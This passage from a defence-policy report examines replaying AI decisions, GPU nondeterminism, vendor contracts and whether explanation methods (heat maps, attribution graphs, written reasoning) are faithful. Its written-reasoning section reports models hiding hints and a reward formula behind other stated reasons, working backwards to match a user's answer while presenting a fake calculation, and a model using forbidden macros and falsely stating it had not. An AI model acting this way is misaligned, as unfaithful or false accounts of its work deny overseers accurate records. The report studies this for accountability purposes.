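Participants at the Canberra workshop wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision that turned out badly. An investigator can use the event log to trace the ambulance incident back to a score of 0.31, but has to run the network again to learn what would have raised the score above 0.5.

A frozen model allows this because it is a fixed calculation. If the same program does the same arithmetic on the same numbers, it must produce the same result, whether or not anyone understands it:

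$$\text{output} = f(\text{weights},\ \text{input},\ \text{state},\ \text{seed})$$

The state is whatever the program has stored from earlier inputs, and the seed is the number from which it generates any "random" numbers. The function $f$ is the arithmetic as a particular program performs it on particular hardware. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* points out that a weapon may run on fixed rules in the field even though those rules came from training. Replay doesn't depend on where the rules came from.

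To replay a decision exactly, Defence would have to preserve:

- the weights of the version that ran, and settings such as the 0.5 threshold
- the input as the network received it, after any shrinking or cropping
- the state, which for a language model includes the whole conversation and any documents it looked up
- the random seed, and the rule for which random number each step uses
- the software, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the number format
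- the hardware, or at least a processor of the same model

The last item could be difficult for an aircraft that stays in service for decades, because its processor may go out of production. Before retiring the old hardware, the contractor could run a few thousand stored frames on both processors and record how much the scores differ.

### Rounding and shared processors

The software and hardware matter because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The answer depends on the order:

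$$((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100$$

$$(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 100 + 0.8 \rightarrow 101$$

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 three times. Real processors keep more digits, but a neural network adds millions of numbers, and small differences can build up.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of addition changes on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large networks. A GPU contains many small processors. It may split a single sum between two of them and then add the parts, but if it has four sums to do, it may give each processor whole sums to add from left to right. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, so the order of addition, and occasionally the answer, can depend on how many other people are using the server.

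The emblem classifier has its own processor and scores one frame at a time, so batching shouldn't affect it. A replay on a different processor might give 0.3100002 instead of 0.31, but both scores are below a threshold of 0.5, so the decision would be the same. Language models are more sensitive to rounding because they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes a single token, the rest of the answer can change too.

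The best-known demonstration that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, so in theory every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but 992 continued with one token and 8 with another.

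The researchers then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, concludes that a zero temperature and a fixed seed aren't enough for replay, and that a replay is valid only on the same model of GPU with the same software versions. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change its output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

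### Deterministic language models in 2026

Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to prevent this. vLLM's documentation for its mode, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta version and lists the models that the developers have tested.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked both programs by running the same text in different ways, such as alone or in a batch, and comparing the scores the model gave every possible next token. On Llama 3.1, which is on vLLM's list, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3, which isn't on the list, none did; the best matched in 447 comparisons and the worst in 209. Many of these mismatches might not have changed the text, because a tiny change in the scores usually doesn't affect which token scores highest. But a buyer can't assume that a "deterministic"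 mode works for every model.

Qin and colleagues also built their own program, Vosti, and supported it with machine-checked proofs. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on a single GPU for now, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other hardware, compilers or number formats. They add that a deterministic program can still be wrong, since one that gave every token a score of zero would pass the test.

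Estimates of how much determinism slows inference vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a delay of about 1.8% with a fixed set of software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34.35% slowdown, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when just one of its 11 requests needed a deterministic answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the time to produce one more token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds in vLLM's deterministic mode, but only to 32.6 with their own method. These tests used different models and workloads, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

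The delay could matter in the Army scenario where a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured, a 300-token recommendation would take about 6 seconds normally, 27 seconds in vLLM's deterministic mode and 10 seconds with their method. The extra seconds seem acceptable for most planning and staff work, though a server with thousands of users would need more GPUs.

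Defence has to decide before a run whether to make it deterministic. If the run wasn't deterministic, an investigator can still give the model the recorded answer up to any point and check the probability it assigns to the next recorded token. Each prediction starts from the recorded text, so rounding differences can't accumulate from one token to the next. In the Feynman test, this check would probably have shown two almost equally likely candidates for the 103rd token. The check can't show exactly which small difference determined the choice in a given run.

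### Hidden state and missing data

A replay can also fail if the log is incomplete. Suppose the emblem detector lowered its threshold to 0.3 for a minute after detecting another emblem nearby. Whether the ambulance frame triggered a warning would then depend on what the aircraft had filmed earlier, so an investigator who replayed only that frame could get the wrong answer. The contractor can avoid this by saving the program's memory every minute or so and replaying all the frames from the last save before the ambulance frame.

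Systems that look things up create the same problem on a larger scale. If a language model checks a database of hospitals before recommending a target, and someone adds a hospital the next day, the same model may give a different recommendation when the decision is replayed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which concerns systems that look up customers and transactions, points out that a replay with changed live data answers a different question from a replay with the recorded response. An investigator needs the recorded response to learn how the system used the information it had, because a replay with the live database shows what the system would do now.

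*Proof of Execution* (2026) distinguishes between what can be recalculated, what can be replayed from a saved copy, and what nobody captured and so cannot be replayed. It requires a faithful replay only to be consistent with the recorded conditions. If mud on the lens hid the cross, the replay would reproduce 0.31 from an image with no visible cross.

### Changing the ambulance frame

If the replay does reproduce 0.31, that confirms that the log and the stored model belong together. It rules out a corrupted score or the wrong weights file, for instance. But the log already contained the score, so the replay hasn't yet told the investigator much about the cause. It becomes more useful when the investigator changes something and runs the model again. With invented scores, the results might be:

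| Frame | Score | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.31 | No |
| Dust removed from the cross | 0.44 | No |
| Light changed to midday | 0.39 | No |
| Dust removed and light changed | 0.72 | Yes |
| Image turned by 90 degrees | 0.32 | No |
| Cross painted over | 0.29 | No |

Neither removing the dust nor changing the light is enough to produce a warning, but doing both is, so the dust only partly explains why there was no warning originally. The last row is perhaps the most informative. The score hardly falls when there is no cross at all, so the cross contributed almost nothing to the original 0.31, which we couldn't have learned from the log alone.

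The investigator could test other suspicions in the same way, such as a shadow across the cross that nobody had thought to include in the original tests. Five levels each of dust, light, emblem size and blur make $5^4 = 625$ versions of the frame. The classifier could score them in about 21 seconds at its normal rate of 30 a second, though editing the frames would take much longer.

The camera's angle is harder to change, because turning the image doesn't show the roof from another side. But the aircraft tracked the vehicle for 18 seconds before the operator labelled it, which gives about 540 frames from slightly different positions. If the score rose as the aircraft moved round, that would be evidence that the angle affected it, although the distance and the light on the roof would have changed a little too.

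Software that removes dust from an image may leave marks that people don't notice but the network responds to, so the jump to 0.72 might be partly due to the editing. The team should edit the frame in several ways and check whether the results are similar. Better still, it could paint a cross on a truck, cover part of it with dust and film it at the same time of day.

A change that has no effect can mislead too. Mahale analyses a simple chain in which a later step usually copies an earlier one, and both contribute equally to the result. On about one run in ten, the later step does the opposite. If an investigator replays one of those runs and changes only the earlier step, the later step changes in the opposite direction and the result stays the same, even though the earlier step matters. Similarly, in the ambulance example, removing the dust might reveal more of the cross but also brighten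 the roof so much that the cross looks washed out, and the two effects could cancel out.

Even careful re-runs provide evidence about causes without explaining the network's internal reasoning. Two networks could produce all six scores in the table, one mainly by responding to red areas and the other by responding to the outline of a cross. Running both on a blue cross might distinguish them, but the investigator would still be inferring their internal reasoning from their inputs and outputs. This evidence is enough for the looser reading of Defence's policy, which concerns the relationship between inputs and outputs. Replay shows that relationship for the frame that actually went wrong, which tests before deployment can't do.

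Nobody can replay the operator's decision, because the operator now knows that the truck was an ambulance. The investigator could show the recording to ten other operators and count how many notice the cross. But those operators would be watching one short clip, probably with more attention than someone several hours into a shift.

### Systems that learn in the field

All of this assumes a frozen model. In May 2026, The Strategist published an objection based on systems that aren't frozen. The author, who says their company works on such systems, describes "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a system listens to radio signals, classifies them and chooses how to jam them. The system learns from each encounter instead of matching signals against a stored library of threats, and its models change "by the hour". The author says Defence's requirement that the relationship between inputs and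 outputs be traceable is "unachievable in practice" for such systems.

According to the author, Defence normally buys equipment against fixed requirements and accepts it after checking that it behaves as specified, but a system that learns in the field won't keep behaving that way. Even the developers of the leading AI models can't trace an input through billions of parameters to an output. Since Defence makes officials personally accountable for what AI does, the author thinks they will sensibly avoid systems they can't predict, leaving Australian forces without a defence against cheap drones. The author cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The author accepts strict traceability for AI that helps to kill people, but thinks it goes too far for a jammer whose effects are reversible.

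The author has a commercial interest in looser rules, but is right if the policy is read strictly, as requiring that someone be able to follow each signal through the network. The frozen emblem classifier also fails that requirement, so the failure has little to do with learning in the field.

On the looser reading, the objection is much weaker. A network that changes every hour is still a fixed calculation at any given moment. If the system saves its weights, an investigator can load the copy that was running at 14:20, feed it the recorded signal and see how the response depends on the signal. The copies don't take much room. A network with 50 million parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes

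$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 2 = 100{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 100 MB. Hourly copies take 2.4 GB a day, which would fit on a cheap memory card.

Hourly copies alone aren't enough if the weights change after every encounter, because the version that chose a particular response may have existed for only a few minutes. The system could save a copy whenever it jams something, which would take 50 GB a day for five hundred copies. Or it could save one copy an hour, along with the data for every update and the order in which it used that data. An investigator could then repeat the learning up to the moment of the response. This needs less storage for the weights, but it works only if the learning is deterministic too.

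The radio signals are likely to need more storage than the weights. Recording a band 100 MHz wide takes at least 100 million samples a second. At four bytes each, that is 400 MB a second, or 1.44 TB an hour. The system would probably have to keep only a few seconds of signal around each response. Ten seconds would take 4 GB, as much as 40 copies of the network.

Saved copies can also show when a system's behaviour changed, a use the article doesn't consider. Suppose the jammer starts to interfere with an ambulance service's radios in the afternoon. An investigator can play the same radio signal to each of the day's 24 hourly copies and find the hour when the response changed. If the response changed only once, the investigator can find that hour in at most five runs by testing the middle copy and halving the range each time. The investigator can then examine the data the system learned from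 in that hour.

But the saved copies help only after the harm is done. The 14:00 version may have been saved without being tested before it started jamming. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that testing offers "limited guarantees" for AI that adapts in unforeseen conditions, and saving a copy doesn't change that. Each hourly update would also raise the unsettled question of whether a retrained system needs a new legal review. A replay also can't show how a drone would have reacted to a different jamming signal, because the signals recorded after the first response depend partly on that response.

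The author suggests basing accountability on how rigorously the system is tested and how people supervise it. The author says Defence treats soldiers similarly, judging them on whether they acted reasonably and not on outcomes they couldn't have foreseen. This is sensible, but a test result applies only to the version tested, and this system updates hourly. The proposal would be stronger if the system automatically tested each update before using it. It could run the new weights on a fixed set of recorded signals, including emergency and civilian radio, and keep the previous weights if the new ones did worse. Conventional software could also block certain frequencies and limit the jammer's power regardless of the network's output. Testing each update might delay the system's adaptation by a few minutes, which could be a serious disadvantage in a fight with drones, and it wouldn't cover signals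 that nobody had recorded.

So the objection defeats the strict reading, but not a requirement to save what is needed to replay a decision. Its most convincing point is that Defence can't know beforehand what the next version will do with a new signal, although it can find out afterwards what each version did.

### Models that someone else runs

In all these cases, Defence or its contractor has the weights. If Defence uses a language model on a vendor's servers, it may have only its own questions and the answers. The vendor may update the model, change its hidden instructions or move it to different GPUs without telling anyone. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, notes that "hosted models drift" and so doesn't claim to replay a vendor's model exactly. The recorder can re-run the rest of a system with the model's recorded answers, which might show that a conventional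 program mishandled a good answer. It can also substitute a different answer to show what the rest of the system would have done, though this feature is still experimental. Neither method would show why the model gave a bad answer.

A vendor relationship can also end suddenly. In The Cove's example, an executive order terminated the AI company Anthropic's contract with the American government in February 2026, leading to court cases in March and April. If Australian Defence lost a supplier in a similar way, investigators starting work a month later might find that nobody was obliged to run the old model. Participants at the Canberra workshop also worried that relying on overseas suppliers would leave Defence with proprietary systems subject to American arms-export rules.

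The simplest answer is for Defence to run a model whose weights it holds, on its own computers. It may still know little about how the developer trained the model, but it can replay decisions. Otherwise it depends on the contract. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute for peace research, describes procurement as a pivotal mechanism for putting commitments on responsible military AI into practice, and here it may be the only one available. Drawing partly on Mahale's list of what a replay needs, a contract could provide that:

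- the vendor uses a named version of the model and doesn't change it without notice
- the vendor keeps the weights and software of every version that Defence has relied on, even after the contract ends, or deposits them with a third party
- the vendor runs the model deterministically for agreed purposes, and records the hardware and software it used
- Defence receives the complete input for each answer, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, along with the seed
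- Defence's investigators may re-run the model with altered inputs, or watch the vendor do it
- everyone who holds part of the log uses the same identifier for each decision, and the contract states who holds which part

Mahale notes that the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while companies must keep a high-risk system's technical documents for ten years. In most cases, an investigation that began after a year could therefore have a full description of the system but no record of what it did. Defence should ask for the logs, technical documents and model weights to be kept for the same period. A vendor might reasonably charge for this, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, and keeping old GPUs working costs more than the storage.

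A coalition partner is harder to bind than a vendor. In The Cove's scenario, the Australians did not build or review the partner's model and "cannot fully audit" its recommendations. The partner is unlikely to hand over the weights of a targeting system, but it might agree to re-run the model on inputs the Australians choose, with an Australian observer present. If both countries recorded the fingerprint of the weights file at the time of the strike, the observer could check that the partner had loaded the same version.

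If the partner refuses, the Australian record will contain the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any evidence Australia gathered itself. An Australian investigator could re-examine only that evidence and the commander's use of it.

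## Can the reasons inside a neural network be recorded?

The emblem classifier's internal values for the ambulance frame are easy to store. If the network has a million units, the values fit in a 2 MB file at two bytes each. One entry might be 1.73, the output of unit 412,907.

To get reasons from a network's internal values, someone has to interpret them, for example by saying that unit 412,907 responds to red edges, and that interpretation could be wrong. Labelling units one by one seldom works, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. So Defence can store the internal values of any network it holds, but it can record reasons only if someone has a reliable way to interpret those values.

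### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. "The network missed the emblem because of the dust" is plausible, since dust could make a person miss it too. If the network had really learned to look for the white tents that often appear near red crosses, and there were no tents on the road, that explanation would be unfaithful. A team that believed it would collect more dusty images and leave the real fault in place. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst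 case.

Nobody can look up a network's true reasons and compare them with an explanation, so researchers test what the explanation predicts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. The changes must also be of a kind the model was trained on. If an explanation attributes 0.4 of the score to the cross, hiding the cross should lower the score by about 0.4. But if the team hides it under a grey square and the training data had no grey squares, the square itself may cause part of the drop.

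### How a heat map is made

The usual way to explain an image classifier's output is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier's score. Some methods use the same calculus as training, but work out how a small change in each pixel would alter the score. Other methods hide parts of the image and record how the score changes.

Either way, each part of the image receives a number called an attribution. One popular way to calculate it, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together. For an image with only two parts, A and B, the attribution of A is

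$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f(A) - f(\varnothing)\big) + \big(f(A,B) - f(B)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(A)$ is the score when only A is visible and $f(\varnothing)$ is the score when both parts are hidden. The formula averages what A adds by itself and what it adds when B is already there. Take a frame with a clean emblem, and let the parts be the cross and the roof around it. With invented scores:

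| Visible | Score with the rest painted grey | Score with the rest painted black |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cross only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Roof only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With grey paint, the attribution of the cross is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.15 - 0.05) + (0.80 - 0.10)\big] = 0.40$$

and the roof gets 0.35. With black paint, the cross gets 0.55 and the roof only 0.20. The network, the frame and the formula are the same in both cases, but one heat map shows the cross and the roof as almost equally important and the other shows the cross as dominant.

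Both pairs add up to 0.75, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. This property is called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers also use completeness as a test, but that methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the method has divided it correctly.

Testing every combination of two parts takes four runs of the network, but a grid of 14 by 14 patches would take $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$. In practice, programs try a few thousand combinations and estimate the rest, which adds some random error.

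The same formula can divide up the replay results for the ambulance. Removing the dust and changing the light together raised the score from 0.31 to 0.72. The formula attributes 0.23 of that 0.41 increase to removing the dust and 0.18 to changing the light. These figures don't show the most useful finding, that neither change was enough for a warning by itself.

A heat map of the ambulance frame would also be of little use. Painting over the cross lowered the score by only 0.02, so a faithful map would be almost blank there and wouldn't show why the drop was so small.

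### Testing heat maps

The best-known test of these methods, Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), used two experiments. In one, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and made the heat maps again. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

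Some methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two widely used ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any access to the network. Such a map might outline the ambulance clearly and impress an inquiry even if the network's scores were random.

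*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed in its own tests, which used images containing several objects. So a contractor can't rely on a published list of approved methods and should repeat the experiments with its own network and footage, which takes few resources. Nobody should file a heat map that barely changes when the network's weights are scrambled.

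Passing shows only that a heat map depends on the network. Researchers have since tried to measure how faithful the maps are, but they don't agree on how. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the true attributions are usually unknown, so most measures only rank methods against one another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that even the ranking depends heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels, which is the same problem as with the grey and black paint.

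Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which tests whether the network's score stays high when only the highlighted parts of the input are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the score falls when those parts are deleted.

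Suppose an ambulance has a clean cross on its roof and another on its bonnet, and the classifier scores it 0.90. Map A highlights the whole roof cross, while Map B highlights just the centres of both crosses.

| Map | Score with only the highlighted parts | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Map A does better on sufficiency because one cross is enough for a high score, while Map B does better on comprehensiveness because deleting the centres spoils both crosses. The two measures test different claims about the network, so neither is mistaken.

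Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of measure has to be justified by the setting in which it is used. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. They find that even this law supports only some of the choices in a bank's proposed method and leaves others open. MEAID gives much less guidance. If a contractor can pick the measure after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that favours its explanation, so Defence should specify the measure in the contract.

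Some current measures don't test faithfulness. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on nine measures, including whether the hottest pixel falls on the object in the image. If the network responds to tents rather than the object, a faithful map would put the hottest pixel on a tent and do badly on that measure. Another difficulty, raised in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), is that an altered image can produce the expected score through internal steps that differ from the original's.

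When researchers have checked attributions against experiments inside a model, the two have agreed only weakly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to score the importance of 116 internal features of a language model, then changed each feature to measure its effect on the output. The correlation between score and effect was 0.26 in one set of tests and 0.28 in another. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.28 means that SHAP picks the more important of two features about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. SHAP's scores were of little or no use for predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Attribution may be easier for pixels than for internal features, but that needs to be tested.

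### Building the reasons in

Instead of explaining a finished network, a team can build one that has to pass through concepts with names. A concept-based emblem classifier would first score the frame for "red patch" and "cross shape", and a simple rule would then combine the two. If the rule multiplies them, the log for the ambulance might show

$$0.88 \times 0.35 \approx 0.31$$

The network had detected the colour but not the shape. A shape score of 0.57 would have been enough to trigger a warning. This explanation is faithful by design for the last step, because the program did calculate the score that way. How the network got from the pixels to 0.35 is still opaque.

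In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known experiment on how much accuracy a network loses when it has to base its answers on named concepts. They trained networks to identify 200 species of bird by first identifying 112 concepts, such as wing colour. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong. The concept model got 19.9% wrong when its two parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. On a second task, grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy can therefore range from nothing to several percentage points, and it probably depends on whether the chosen concepts contain the information the task needs.

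People also have to label the concepts. With ten concepts, a training set of 50,000 images needs 500,000 labels. A concept score can also contain information about other features. For example, when the developers train both parts together, the network may use small differences in the "cross shape" score to pass along information about tents. The team can check for this by measuring how often each concept score is right on test images, including images with tents and no crosses.

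This approach seems the most promising for the emblem classifier. The law already describes what a protective emblem looks like, so the team has most of the concepts it needs, and the log needs only a few extra numbers per frame. A loss of two percentage points would still be serious if it meant the classifier missed more ambulances.

### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models are too large and general for anyone to list their concepts in advance, so researchers try to discover the concepts in a trained model.

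The most developed method is the attribution graph, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They train a second network to imitate parts of the first. The imitation uses a very large number of units called features, only a few of which are active at once, so each tends to respond to something a person can name. The researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the next, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them:

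$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\, w_{s \rightarrow t}$$

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". If a Texas feature had an activation of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" had a weight of 0.5, it would add 2 to "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from the Dallas features to "say Austin".

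A graph like this describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. So the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much better evidence than the graph, because it tested a prediction based on the graph against the original model, and the prediction could have failed.

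The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues give some reasons for the failures, along with measurements from a smaller model:

- The imitation alone chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones.
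- To make up the difference, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply the correct numbers but have no meaning that anyone can read. In one of their comparisons, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt through readable features.
- A feature's influence in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of suppressing it in the original. By the same rough conversion as for SHAP, that means picking the stronger of two effects about 76% of the time.
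- The graphs take the model's attention as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another, and the graphs don't explain why it moves what it does.

The graphs don't explain attention, which matters for military use. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A graph might likewise fail to show why a planning assistant chose one of three numbered courses of action. Each graph also explains only one token, so a 300-token recommendation could need hundreds of graphs, which people would have to interpret.

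### Improvements since 2025

Much of the later work deals with attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to Anthropic's graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) offers an improved method for finding why each part of the attention mechanism attends where it does. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), anyone can now use a public website to make graphs that include attention, though for a model with just 1.7 billion parameters.

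Other researchers have reduced the manual work or extended the method. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the parts of a graph automatically. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles both images and text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. The imitations may be getting better too. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), an imitation of a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The model was tiny and the prompts were different, so that figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50%. No newer figure seems to have replaced the one in four.

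A result from October 2026 weakens the case for using the graphs as evidence. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained the imitating network more than once with different random starting values. Of about a million features in the largest version, only about 22,000 had a close match in another run, and about half of those corresponded to single units of the original model. Two experts who each trained their own tool could therefore give an inquiry graphs made of largely different parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a selection of the original model's own units, with a small correction, predicted its outputs better than the imitating network's features did. Building graphs from these units could eventually make them more reproducible, since everyone who has the model has the same units.

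Anthropic has also had a language model describe the internal values in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model turns a list of internal values into a short text, and another copy rebuilds the values from the text alone. Training rewards texts that make the rebuilt values more accurate. The rebuilt values captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

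The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in their details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes and use the method to generate hypotheses. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. An inquiry into why a planning assistant disregarded a sensor could likewise use the descriptions to form a hypothesis and other methods to check it.

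*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why the check is necessary. Training rewards a text only for containing enough information to identify a set of internal values, and such a text can still misdescribe what those values do, much as a car's number plate identifies the car without showing how the engine works.

All these methods need access to the inside of the model. If Defence uses a vendor's model over a network connection, only the vendor can apply them.

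### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Defence can easily log this text, and a reviewing officer can read it without training. But the text is another output of the model and may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it may not be the record MEAID asks for.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the cosine is about 0.76. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, since $4 / 5 = 0.8$. Anyone who read only the written working would have seen a normal calculation with a small error.

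In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once as normal and once with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark by the user or an answer hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, and in the rest they gave other reasons.

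Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, behaved similarly in a smaller test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who asked it for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added to its instructions a formula that rewarded even numbers. Then it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. When they altered the model's internal values to represent a penalty instead of the reward, odd answers became more common, so the formula was influencing the choice. They caution that the behaviour is sensitive to the exact wording.

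In another case they describe, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. If a military system did the same, the false statement would go into the event log, and a hash chain would protect it like any other entry.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings could contribute to unfaithful explanations, since people reward the ones that sound good. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes using attribution graphs to find written steps that don't match the internal ones, but this detector would have the graphs' weaknesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because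 conclusions vary with the test, the task and the model.

The text is still worth keeping. If it includes a statement that the model discounted a report of a hospital because the report was old, investigators know that the report was in the model's input, and they can change the report's date and run the model again. If the hospital doesn't appear in the text, they can't conclude that it had no influence.

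### The officer and the whaling boat

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the fullest public description of what explanations might do in a system like the emblem classifier. The white paper, by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through three imagined missions.

In one example, a submarine's periscope picks up a boat that the classifier can't confidently identify. Its two leading guesses are a training ship, which counts as fairly civilian, at 28%, and a patrol boat at 20%. A warning appears on the officer's screen. The officer clicks to open two heat maps, and the software logs the click. One map shows that the front of the boat led to the military label. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

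HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB tried the classifier and the heat maps on a real photograph of such a boat. They used RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and needs no access to the network's internals. So the example is technically realistic, but they chose the single photograph for the purpose. They didn't measure how often the heat maps were right or whether the maps helped officers make better decisions.

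The heat map only had to show the officer where to look. If it had highlighted the wrong part of the boat, the officer would have zoomed in, found nothing of interest and looked elsewhere. An inquiry would rely on the map far more heavily if it cited it as proof that the harpoon caused the military score. The inquiry would at least need to edit the harpoon out of the image and check whether the score fell.

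The example also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. The ambulance triggered no warning, so the operator would have had no reason to open a heat map.

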